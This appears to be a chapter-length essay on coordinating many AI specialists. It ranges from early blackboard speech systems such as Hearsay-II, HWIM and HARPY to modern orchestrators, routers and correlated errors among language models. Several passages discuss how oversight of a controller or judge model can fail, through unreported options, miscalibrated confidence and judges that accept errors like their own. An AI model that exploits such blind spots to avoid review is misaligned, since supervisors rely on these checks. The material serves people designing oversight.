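A person could read a task's priority in Hearsay-II but could not tell from the number what strategy lay behind it. The researchers had watched training runs and adjusted some of the scheduler's parameters until the system did well. Policy specialists also had no clean way to make requests. To get more words in one part of the recording, a policy specialist had to post an artificial hypothesis or alter existing data to try to trigger the right specialist. Erman and Lesser designed a separate kind of entry, called a goal, that described what the system needed and that any capable specialist could answer, but they did not build it. With goals on the blackboard, a reader could have seen what the system was trying to do as well as what it had found.

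Other projects of the period also made control readable to people. HASP, which Penny Nii and Edward Feigenbaum developed at Stanford to identify ships from underwater sound, organised its work around events. An event could be a change on the blackboard, the arrival of a time when something was predicted to happen, or a problem that needed more evidence. One set of rules chose which event to handle, and the type of event determined which specialists ran. An analyst could therefore ask what had prompted a step and get an answer in terms of ships and signals.

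CRYSALIS, a system that worked out protein structures from X-ray data, organized its control as a hierarchy. Rules at the top chose a general strategy and a region of the protein to work on. Rules in the middle turned the strategy into a task and selected specialists for it, and the specialists at the bottom changed the blackboard. This structure lets a supervisor tell which level made a bad decision. For example, if the right specialists ran on the wrong region, the fault lay with the top-level rules.

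Randall Davis, also at Stanford, addressed the problem with meta-rules, which are rules about other rules. A medical system such as Mycin might have dozens of rules that applied to the same patient, and a meta-rule recommended an order for trying them. For an infection in a pelvic abscess, for example, one meta-rule recommended trying rules that mention one family of bacteria before rules that mention another. A doctor could read that advice, disagree with it and change it, which would be very difficult if the same preference were hidden in the order of the program's instructions.

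Balzer, Erman and colleagues went further in *Hearsay-III* (1980) by giving control its own blackboard. They argued that scheduling was complex enough to need the same treatment as the original problem. Every waiting action became an entry on the scheduling blackboard, and scheduling specialists could attach priorities to these entries, group them, or post notes such as which interpretations currently had the highest ratings. This separated knowledge of which steps were possible from knowledge of which were worth taking. The program that ran the actions could then be very simple, and might only take entries from the front of a queue and run them until the queue was empty.

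Hearsay-III could also suspend a line of reasoning. If an interpretation broke one of the system's constraints, for example by combining two incompatible results, the system marked that context as "poisoned". Until the problem was fixed, only special specialists that diagnosed and corrected it could act there. A supervisor of a present-day ensemble would want a similar way to stop one part of the work while the rest goes on. In 1980 there was little evidence of how well the design worked, because Balzer and colleagues had tested it only on two small puzzles, one in arithmetic and one in code-breaking. They were building three larger applications, and their early experience suggested that scheduling was still difficult.

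Barbara Hayes-Roth developed the idea most fully in the mid-1980s with a system called BB1, which recorded its control decisions on a separate control blackboard. The levels of this blackboard ran from the overall problem through a strategy and a current focus down to the single action chosen for the next step. Because these decisions were entries like any others, BB1 could explain an action by showing which focus it served and which strategy the focus came from. This required more computation and another body of knowledge that somebody had to write and check. Bad strategies on a control blackboard are easier to diagnose than a bad formula, but they lead to equally bad choices.

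### Orchestrators and routers

Present-day systems distribute the three decisions differently. Meta's orchestrator is an ordinary program, so an engineer can read its rules in advance. Language models make the decisions in Han and Zhang's system and in Anthropic's proof experiment. A language model can adapt its plan to a situation that no programmer foresaw, which Meta's program cannot do. It can also write a reason for each decision, but that reason is more text from the same model, whereas BB1's explanation displayed the entries that the scheduler had actually used.

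*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether central control helps. It compares five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents whose answers the system combines at the end, agents under a central orchestrator, agents that exchange messages as equals, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct messages. The study tested 260 combinations of these arrangements with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tasks in web browsing, financial analysis, game planning, office work, software engineering and command-line work. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, which was often not the case in earlier comparisons.

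No arrangement was best on every task. Central control improved on the single agent by a relative 80.8 percent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Agents that worked as equals gained 9.2 percent on web browsing. On planning, where each step constrains the next, every group did between 39 and 70 percent worse than the single agent, because the agents had to divide a fixed budget and use part of it for coordination, which left less for each agent's reasoning. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45 percent of a task. Models have improved considerably since that study, so a single agent probably passes this level on many more tasks now, and the benefit of using a group has to be shown again for each one.

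The study's statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, but it picked the best arrangement in 87 percent of the cases held back for testing. It is therefore more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting how well it will perform.

The figures most relevant to oversight are Kim and colleagues' measurements of how much each arrangement amplified the errors in the agents' traces. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents and still 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the orchestrator checked results before combining them, while mistakes by independent agents went straight into the final answer. Independent agents do not see one another's work, so they could not have misled each other. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the check rather than from choosing who acts, and a group without an orchestrator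 might gain a good part of it from a separate checker.

Larger groups also take more work to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens teams of agents used to develop web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again, while the total kept increasing. These figures measure token use, not quality, and the best team size surely depends on the task. Anthropic's thousand agents could work on separate mathematical statements, which are much easier to divide among agents than the work of building one application.

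A router is a simpler kind of controller that usually just sends each request to one of several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length first. Many users complained that the new system was worse than its predecessor. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the switch had been broken for part of the launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI adjusted the rules for switching and promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

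This could happen even if both models were working properly. Users could not easily see which model had produced an answer, so they mistook a fault in control for a lack of ability in GPT-5 as a whole. Someone monitoring the router could have found the problem quickly, because a sudden fall in the share of requests reaching the slower model is easy to detect. Any single answer would have been much weaker evidence, since a fast model also gives poor answers when the router is working properly.

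### Is it enough to oversee the controller?

The router's failure suggests that a supervisor with limited time would reasonably look at the orchestrator first. A person cannot follow a thousand agents, but one orchestrator makes far fewer decisions than the agents make steps, and every assignment passes through it. If it is an ordinary program, the person can read its rules before it runs. It is also the obvious place to stop the whole group.

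A controller depends on the information that the specialists give it. Hearsay-II's scheduler relied on their ratings and on the response frames that their own condition programs had written. If a specialist rated its results too highly, the scheduler would send more work in that direction, and its decisions would look sensible to anyone who read the same ratings. Even a scheduler with no faults could therefore lead the system to the wrong sentence. HWIM's guarantee had the same limit, and so does an orchestrator that chooses its next step from an agent's summary of its work.

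Some decisions never reach the controller. Hearsay-II's scheduler could not prioritize a word still in the word specialist's private store, and policy specialists could change the order of the whole search from outside the scheduler. In the Google system, if a helper with the right file does not volunteer, the main agent has no decision to make about that helper, and a log of the main agent's choices will not show that anything went wrong.

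A controller's record may also leave out the actions it did not choose. The published account of the Feigenbaum sentence lists the steps the system took but omits the actions the scheduler never selected. One of these would have extended "Shaw and Marvin", a wrong phrase, so the omission does not matter here. When the answer is wrong, however, the most useful fact may be that the right action was waiting but always ranked second. Hearsay-II could have recorded this, because it calculated a priority for every waiting task. An orchestrator built on a language model may never list its options unless its designers require it to.

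The orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' study caught many errors by examining the results of the agents below it, which is a point in favor of controller oversight. But a supervisor who relies on that examination has to know how good it is, and can only find out by independently checking some of the results the orchestrator approved. Anthropic's proof experiment used Lean for such a check, so a poor decision by the lead agent could waste time or leave the proof unfinished, but could not make a false proof pass. Most other work has no such software, so people who oversee the controller must also look directly at a sample of what the specialists produce, including some of the work the controller rejected.

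## Confidence: when ratings from different specialists can be combined

Hearsay-II's scheduler compared ratings for words, phrases and whole sentences when it chose the next task. This assumes that a rating means the same thing wherever it comes from, as does settling a disagreement by taking the higher-rated answer. Suppose one specialist is right nine times out of ten when it gives a rating of 85, and another is right only half the time at that rating. A system that treats the two ratings as equal will favour the second specialist too often.

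A specialist is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If two specialists are calibrated, a system can compare their ratings. Combining the ratings is harder, because the system also needs to know how often the specialists make the same mistakes. Two doctors who read the same mislabelled blood test may agree and both be wrong, even if each has an excellent record.

### How good Hearsay-II's ratings were

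In Hearsay-II, one specialist rated the hypotheses of all the others. It ran immediately after any of them created or changed a hypothesis, using the information they had attached. The ratings therefore shared a scale from 0 to 100, but Erman and colleagues call the scale arbitrary, so a rating of 85 for a word did not mean an 85 percent chance that the word was right. They also call the rules for combining ratings ad hoc. The team had devised them for this system without a general theory of evidence.

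The ratings of single words were poor, though better than random. The correct word ranked between fourth and fifth out of 21 on average, whereas random ratings would have placed it about eleventh.

Word sequences did better because the grammar also had to allow them, and it allowed only 1.7 percent of all ordered pairs of words in the vocabulary. A correct pair always passed this test, so if wrong pairs passed no more often than random ones, a correct pair was about 59 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The test was still too weak by itself. The 90 candidate words in the sentence about Feigenbaum and Feldman form about 8,000 ordered pairs, and about 136 of those would pass by chance, so the specialist also checked how well the sounds fitted where the two words met.

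The strength of the grammar also affected how likely a phrase was to be correct when two searches met and merged their phrases. With more complex grammars, which let more words follow one another, mergers were more common, but the share that produced a correct phrase fell from about 80 percent to about 35 percent. Agreement between two searches was much stronger evidence when they were unlikely to meet by accident.

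Erman and colleagues found that a merged phrase was more credible than either of its parts, but the ratings did not reflect this. The final sentence about Feigenbaum and Feldman got 85, between the 86 and 84 of the two phrases that formed it. The wrong phrase "are Reddy" had scored 91, so ranking the hypotheses by rating alone would have put a wrong two-word fragment above the complete, correct sentence.

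### How BBN gave its scores a meaning

BBN took a more formal approach with HWIM. It started from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(sentence | sound) = P(sentence) × P(sound | sentence) / P(sound)

The first term on the right is the probability that somebody would say the sentence, which depends on grammar, meaning and the situation. The second is the probability that the sentence would produce the recorded sound. The last, the probability of the sound itself, is the same for every sentence that covers the whole recording, so a system can ignore it when comparing complete sentences. But as BBN explained in a progress report, a system can correctly rank phrases that cover different parts of the recording only if it accounts for the probability of each stretch of sound itself.

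HWIM's word score did this one segment at a time. For each segment, the program divided the probability of the observed sound, given the expected one, by the overall probability of observing that sound. It then multiplied the results together, so a short word at the start of a recording and a long one at the end got scores on the same scale.

The full calculation would have required the probability of each segment given everything before it. BBN simplified this by considering only the neighbouring segments, and its report says it assumed independence "only where independence is well motivated". Other parts of the system were less rigorous. For example, the report calls the weights that guided the grammar program an "intuitive, though experienced, guess".

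Another specialist, the verifier, checked a predicted word by synthesising it and measuring how far the result differed from the recording. This distance was not a probability, so BBN could not sensibly add it to the word-matching specialist's score. *Speech Understanding Systems* (Woods, Bates and colleagues, 1976) describes how the team converted it. They collected the distances for 300 words that the verifier had checked, of which about 50 were correct. They plotted how often each distance occurred among the correct words and among all the words, and fitted a smooth curve to each plot. To score a new word, the program divided the height of the first curve at that word's distance by the height of the second, and took the logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the control program could add the two specialists' scores.

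The procedure is simple, and a supervisor could use it on any specialist whose past answers somebody has checked. However, BBN had only fifty correct words from which to estimate the shape of a curve. Adding the scores also assumed that the two specialists made mistakes independently, although both worked from the same recording and an unclear word could mislead both.

Rare events were harder to calibrate. The program that divided the recording into segments sometimes ran two speech sounds together, and BBN wanted the probability of each such error. With 83 segment types and 105 speech sounds, there were more than 900,000 possible combinations, but segmentation errors of this general kind made up only about 3 percent of the samples. The team therefore grouped similar sounds and estimated one probability for each group, which made the figures less precise.

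Better scoring helped BBN's HWIM identify the three nasal consonants of English, the sounds at the end of "ram", "ran" and "rang". The top-scoring consonant was correct 90 percent of the time, up from 70 to 75 percent. Woods and colleagues thought a change in the gaps between scores was more important. The other two consonants often scored much lower when the top choice was right, but the correct one scored almost as high when the top choice was wrong. A scheduler that widens its search when ratings are close, as Hearsay-II's did, needs gaps that indicate whether the top choice is likely to be right.

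Calibration can also go wrong unnoticed. Partway through tests in June 1976, the BBN team discovered that HWIM was using error statistics from a method they thought they had abandoned some time before. The scores would have looked normal. A supervisor who relies on calibrated ratings therefore needs to know which data and which version of the method produced them.

### The odds formula and the effect of copying

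Bayes' theorem is easiest to use for combining reports when it is written in odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × ...

Each LR is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a specialist's report if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of the same report if the hypothesis is false. If a specialist says yes to 90 percent of true hypotheses and 10 percent of false ones, its yes has a likelihood ratio of 9.

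Suppose the odds are even at the start, and two such specialists both report that the hypothesis is true. If their errors are independent, the odds become 1 × 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, and the chance that the hypothesis is false is about 1.2 percent. If the second specialist instead copied the first, its report would have been the same whether or not the hypothesis was true, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the first report is known. The odds then stay at 9 to 1, and the chance that the hypothesis is false is 10 percent.

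Partial copying weakens the combined evidence nearly as much as full copying. If the second specialist copies the first in a random half of cases and judges independently in the rest, the odds after two yeses are about 15.5 to 1, much closer to the 9 to 1 of full copying than to the 81 to 1 of full independence.

Majority voting has the same weakness. If three specialists each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1³ of cases, or 2.8 percent. But if the three are always right or wrong together in half of all cases, still with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent in the other half, the majority is wrong in 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2.8 percent of cases, or 6.4 percent. Adding more specialists of this kind could never bring the rate below 5 percent, because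 the shared errors alone contribute that much.

Checking each specialist's record separately would not reveal the problem, since each is still wrong exactly 10 percent of the time. Detecting it requires comparing their errors case by case.

### Mycin's certainty factors

The designers of the medical system Mycin also began with Bayes' theorem. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter about the project, they first tried to treat the weights on Mycin's rules as probabilities but gradually gave up a purely probabilistic interpretation. They replaced it with certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Expert physicians supplied the numbers by estimating how strongly a piece of evidence tended to prove or disprove a hypothesis, as *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* explains. At the time, many AI researchers doubted that probability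 theory was practical for such work. According to Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model*, certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, Mycin combined them as a + b × (1 − a), so the second rule removed a fraction b of the doubt left by the first. The formula was easy to calculate and never gave a result above 1. But two factors of 0.8 gave 0.96 whether the rules used separate findings or the same finding in different words, and in the second case the result should have stayed at 0.8. Someone writing a new rule might not know that an older one already used the same evidence, and the two numbers would not show it.

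Mycin's formula can also be inaccurate when the reports are independent. In the original definition, a positive certainty factor is the share of the initial doubt that a piece of evidence removes. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a probability of 50 percent to 90 percent, so its factor is 0.8. Two such reports give a factor of 0.96 and a probability of 98 percent, close to the 98.8 percent from the odds formula. But if the disease affects only 1 percent of patients, two independent reports of the same strength should raise the probability to 45 percent, while Mycin's formula would raise it to about 15 percent. A method can therefore seem accurate for common conditions but greatly understate the evidence for rare ones.

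Edward Shortliffe developed the method with Bruce Buchanan. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he later wrote with Heckerman, describes the method's theoretical and practical limitations and recommends belief networks, which overcome many of them. A belief network is a graph that shows which facts depend directly on which others. If two findings have a common cause, the graph can include that cause so that the calculation does not count the same evidence twice. The designers still have to notice the connection and estimate its strength.

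### Voting among speech recognisers

A test of real speech systems in 1997 showed both the value of voting and how much the voters' errors overlapped. By then, speech recognisers from different laboratories transcribed the same recordings for a benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Jonathan Fiscus of NIST built a program called ROVER that combined their transcripts. As Fiscus explains in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, the program lined up the transcripts word by word and held a separate vote at each position. A word's score was

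α × (share of systems that chose it) + (1 − α) × (their confidence in it)

where the confidence was either the average or the highest figure that the systems had given. Fiscus chose the value of α that worked best on part of the previous year's data. The table shows the percentage of word errors before and after voting.

| Method | 1996 data, three systems | 1997 test, five systems |
|---|---|---|
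| Best single system | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| Votes only | 43.5 | 39.7 |
| Votes and average confidence | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Votes and highest confidence | 40.4 | 39.4 |

The five systems in the 1997 test had error rates from 44.9 to 50.2 percent, and even the simplest vote had an error rate about 5 points lower than the best system's. If the systems had erred independently and a word had needed three of the five votes, about 45 percent of words would still have been wrong. ROVER did better because it chose the word with the highest score, even without a majority, and the systems often made different mistakes. Two systems with the right word could outvote three that had each chosen a different wrong one.

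But the systems also often made errors in the same places. Fiscus compared the two best, from BBN and CMU, which had almost the same error rate. Of 5,919 stretches of speech that contained errors, 1,493 had errors from only one system. In the other three-quarters, both made errors. A vote could also make a transcript worse when one system had the right word and the others outvoted it.

Confidence scores helped a lot on the 1996 data, but in 1997 their improvement over simple voting was too small to be statistically reliable. Fiscus suggests that the settings from the earlier data did not suit the new systems. Another reason may be that there were fewer ties to break. With three voters, about 5,300 of some 30,000 words ended in a tie, which the program broke arbitrarily when it had no confidence scores. Five voters probably tied less often. In either case, a supervisor could not have assumed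 that a rule for weighing confidence would work as well after the set of systems changed.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Two studies from 2025 examined this question in large numbers of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. This matters for voting because wrong answers do less harm when they are spread across different options.

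On HELM, the average pair of models agreed on 60 percent of these questions, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, average agreement was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. One pair of HELM models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

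Choosing a model from another company reduces shared errors only slightly. When Kim and colleagues held accuracy constant, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 points more often on HELM than models from different companies. On the Hugging Face questions, where the researchers could also control for other model features, the difference was about 7 points. Most of the overlap therefore remains when one developer's model checks another's, as in Microsoft's arrangement with GPT and Claude. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

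Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with another measure. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than this, and a positive value means they agree more. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie. Among 130 models, similarity to other developers' models rose strongly with accuracy.

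Some of this overlap may come from the tests. The chance figures in Kim and colleagues' study assume that all wrong answers are equally attractive, but some are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing an error, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. Both studies also relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now well behind the best. But overlap increased with accuracy in both studies, so it would be unsafe to assume that stronger models have become more independent.

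Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent correct against 41.

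A judge will probably accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge whose own answer is wrong tends to mark the right one as wrong. This is a serious limitation if people use an older, trusted model to check a newer, more capable one, since the judge may reject the answers on which the new model has improved. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model it marks, using questions with known answers. BBN did much the same for its verifier in 1976.

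### What agreement is worth to a supervisor

A supervisor who saves time by checking only the answers on which the models disagree can miss most of the majority's errors, as the example of three specialists shows. If the specialists' errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases. If a single draw determines all three answers half the time, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 17 cases, although each specialist is exactly as accurate as before. Almost 80 percent of the majority's errors are then unanimous, compared with under 4 percent when errors are independent.

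The supervisor can estimate which situation is closer to the truth by checking a random sample of unanimous answers. If the models are unanimous on 1,000 cases and six of the 100 sampled are wrong, their agreement is worth little more than a single model's opinion. The sample should come from the models' actual work, because overlap on exam questions may differ from overlap on legal drafts or code.

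Adding more models is a poor substitute for this check. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would have excluded only 0.3 percent. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20 percent is not an error rate. But an applicant, or anyone reviewing the decision, could learn much less from these 20 rejections than from 20 independent opinions.

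A second opinion is worth more when it uses different evidence. In the odds formula, a report adds nothing if the specialist would have given it whether or not the claim was true. Two models that read the same faulty document may well repeat the same mistake, even if different companies built them. A database lookup, a program that runs the code or a person who calls the supplier can also fail, but usually for other reasons. The models should also answer separately before seeing each other's answers, as the helpers in Salemi and colleagues' system do, because otherwise they may agree only because one copied another.

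A model's stated confidence in its answer needs the same caution. Like the distance from BBN's verifier before calibration, "90 percent sure" may be informative, but its meaning is unknown until somebody compares it with results. The supervisor can collect a few hundred answers from the task at hand, group them by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. If 70 percent of the answers marked "90 percent sure" are right, the system should treat that statement as 70 percent. The supervisor has to repeat the count when the model, its instructions or the kind of task changes. The count also covers only one model at a time, so it doesn't show whether two well-calibrated models are wrong on the same cases.

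## One compiled system against many specialists

While Hearsay-II was under development at CMU, Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built another speech system there, HARPY, which compiled the knowledge of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation into one network before processing any speech. It had no blackboard or scheduler, and a single procedure scored every candidate, so it didn't have to compare ratings from different specialists. In September 1976 HARPY was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same task. This is the strongest historical objection to joining separate experts, because removing the divisions between them produced better results.

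### How HARPY compiled its knowledge

HARPY grew out of two earlier CMU systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Dragon stored its knowledge in one network and searched every path through it. Reddy reported that Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I, but was 5 to 10 times slower. Lowerre analysed which design choices accounted for each system's performance. HARPY, as described in his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities attached to its links and searched only a few of the best paths at a time.

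Compiling knowledge means translating it in advance into a form a program can use directly. HARPY's compiler started from a grammar, a graph of each word's possible pronunciations, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet, as when "did you" becomes "didja". Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a six-sentence language that includes "please help me" and "please show us everything". The compiler first turned the grammar into a network of words, then replaced each word with its pronunciation graph and applied the rules for word boundaries.

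To keep the network small, the compiler sometimes dropped some of the grammar's restrictions. For example, merging the two places where "me" can occur in the tiny language would have made the network also accept "please help me everything". The network for the full language of 1,011 words had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile on a PDP-10, a large computer of the time.

Each node in HARPY's network stood for a short unit of sound, and each path from the start to the end was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. HARPY still had a separate first stage, which used the same programs as Hearsay-II to measure the sound and cut it into segments. A mistake at that stage could cause errors in all the later processing.

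### One step of the search

HARPY compared one segment at a time with the network, from left to right. At any moment, it stored the best path to each active node and that path's total score. The method is called beam search because it follows a narrow band of good paths through the network.

Suppose that after 20 segments three paths are active, with totals of 52, 47 and 40. These numbers are invented, and higher is better. The paths with 52 and 47 are alternative pronunciations of the same word, and both lead to node X. The path with 52 can also continue to node Y, and the path with 40 leads only to node Z. Segment 21's match scores are 9 for X, 2 for Y and 6 for Z.

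The program gives X a total of 61 (52 plus 9) and discards the other route to X because it would have scored only 56. Y gets 54 and Z gets 46. If the program keeps every node within 12 points of the best, it drops Z and keeps X and Y active. It then compares segment 22 with the nodes that follow X and Y.

The beam width, which is the permitted distance from the best score, was fixed, but the number of active nodes varied. Many paths survived where the sound was unclear, and few survived where one path was much better than the rest. The program typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes. It never went back to a path it had dropped, so the researchers adjusted the beam width in test runs to make dropping the right path unlikely.

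This replaced most of what Hearsay-II's scheduler did. The program always worked in the same order and compared only paths that covered the same stretch of sound, so it did not have to weigh a short word at one end of a recording against a long phrase at the other.

### The results of 1976

The table gives the final results of DARPA's programme. SDC is the System Development Corporation. The SRI system is missing because it ran only with a simulated word recogniser. The column for words allowed next gives an average that shows how loosely each grammar restricted the speaker. Researchers calculated this average in several ways, so these figures are useful only for comparison with one another.

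| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Words allowed next | Semantic error (percent) | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARPY | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9 or 26 | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56 | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76 | 92 |

Hearsay-II has two error rates because the researchers tested it with two grammars. The 9 percent rate is for the simpler grammar, which HARPY also used.

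Only HARPY and Hearsay-II can be compared directly, since they had the same task, vocabulary and test material. HWIM answered questions about travel planning and the SDC system retrieved data, both with much looser grammars. HARPY and Hearsay-II also had 20 training sentences from each speaker, while the other two had none. There was no agreed way to adjust for these differences, so the error rates of 56 percent for HWIM and 76 percent for the SDC system are weak evidence against specialists.

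Even in the direct comparison, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate on 22 sentences amounts to two mistakes, and HARPY's rate would produce about one in a test of that size. However, Reddy reports a 16 percent error rate for Hearsay-II on about 100 training sentences with the same grammar, which makes HARPY's lead in accuracy more believable. The difference in speed is much harder to dismiss, because HARPY needed only a third of the computation.

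### Why HARPY won

Erman and colleagues thought three things together explained HARPY's higher accuracy. HARPY was fast enough to keep considering a path even if several of its segments matched badly, while Hearsay-II had to discard possibilities sooner and was more likely to discard the right one. HARPY also had better rules for the sounds at word boundaries. Finally, its developers had tested and tuned it much more, partly because each test took little computing time and partly because they had settled its structure earlier.

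The rules for word boundaries had little to do with the choice between one network and many specialists. Erman and colleagues call the difference in rules an accident of history and see no major reason why Hearsay-II could not have used the same ones. The other two advantages depend at least partly on the design. A faster program can put off its decisions, and its developers can run more tests in the same time. A team that builds a slow system of specialists may therefore end up with worse specialists, because it finds fewer of their faults.

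They replied to HARPY's success by arguing that richer tasks would not fit such a network. All the knowledge had to take one rigid form, and some knowledge, such as what a speaker was likely to ask next, is hard to express as a sequence of sounds. The network also grew very large as the language became more complex. Reddy adds that Hearsay-II's designers wanted it to respond sensibly even when a sentence did not fit the expected grammar. HARPY's network contained only permitted sentences, so it could at best match any other request to the permitted sentence that sounded most like it.

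The reply was a prediction, and the 1976 tests gave it little support. Hearsay-II's own error rate almost tripled with the more complex grammar, and there is no HARPY result for that grammar to compare it with. The size of HARPY's network was also already becoming less of an obstacle. Reddy describes a successor, Locust, that kept the network on disk and loaded parts as needed. Locust was about as fast and accurate on a small computer as HARPY was on a large one.

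Erman and colleagues also conceded that once researchers have found a satisfactory method for a problem, they can compile it and may no longer need a flexible system like Hearsay-II. On this view, separate specialists are most useful while people are still finding out which knowledge a task requires.

### From compiled networks to trained ones

Speech recognition later moved further in Dragon's direction. Dragon's network was a Markov model, and later systems used a form called the hidden Markov model. Each state in such a model has certain probabilities of producing various sounds and of leading to other states. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the sounds and has to infer which states produced them. Developers estimate the probabilities from recordings, so they do not have to specify by hand how often speakers pronounce a word a particular way.

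HARPY's idea of combining everything in advance also survived. *Novel LVCSR Decoder Based on Perfect Hash Automata and Tuple Structures* describes large-vocabulary speech recognisers that join a pronunciation dictionary, a model of sounds and a model of word order in one fixed network, now with probabilities on its links. Developers could still build and improve these three parts separately, so the work was still divided during development, though no longer during the search.

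Neural networks then replaced parts of this design, starting with the scoring of sounds. In an end-to-end system, developers train a single neural network to turn sound into text. It has no hand-written pronunciation dictionary and no separate stage that produces syllables or words for the next stage. The network may still learn something like syllables, but no programmer decided where to store them or what to call them.

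### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and reward), uses this history as one of his main examples in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper while researchers tend to design as if the amount available were fixed. A hand-made division of labour is also human knowledge, since someone had to decide that speech understanding needs a syllable specialist and a word specialist, and that one should work from the other's results. If Sutton is right, general methods will eventually beat systems built on such decisions too.

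The first of the argument's four premises is that AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs. This is true of the early speech systems, including the winner, HARPY, whose grammar, pronunciations and word-boundary rules all came from people. Sutton also notes that neural networks for vision keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. Designers therefore have to choose how much knowledge to build in, and they can't determine that from the premise alone. People also divide work for reasons unrelated to any theory of thought. Meta's engineers, for example, gave each of their agents fewer instructions because a single agent had mixed them up.

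Built-in knowledge does not always help in the short term, though Sutton next claims that it does. After more than two years of work, the January 1976 version of Hearsay-II still got about 90 percent of its sentences wrong, and Dragon had beaten the more hand-crafted Hearsay-I within two years of its first demonstration. These exceptions help Sutton's case because they give researchers even less reason to start with specialists.

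The third premise is that built-in knowledge stops producing gains in the long run and even holds back progress. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision, where success is easy to measure and programs can practise or learn from large collections of data. The pattern may be weaker where examples are rare or people disagree about the right answer. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge holds back progress because time spent on one approach is lost to the other. That fits CMU poorly, because the work on specialists contributed directly to HARPY, which beat Hearsay-II while reusing its programs for processing sound and the same grammar.

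Finally, Sutton argues that breakthroughs come from the opposite approach of scaling up computation through search and learning. Sutton writes that the winning methods in the 1970s contest were more statistical, based on hidden Markov models, and "did much more computation". This describes Dragon well, but HARPY won without Dragon's transition probabilities and used the least computation of the four systems in the final table. The 1976 result is good evidence for broad search through a single network. The very strong evidence for learning from data comes mainly from the following decades.

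Even if all four premises hold, they count only against divisions of labour that people design. In the proof experiment that Martin describes, the lead agent chose how to split the work, so no researcher had to decide in advance which kinds of mathematical specialist the proof would need. Sutton's conclusion is also about performance, and his essay does not consider that a division of labour that slightly lowers accuracy may still be worth keeping if it lets people find errors.

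### Single models and teams at equal compute

Researchers are now making a similar comparison between single language models and teams of them. Teams usually generate more text than a single model, so a fair test must give both the same amount of computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this by limiting thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families, alone and in five kinds of team, on questions that required combining several facts.

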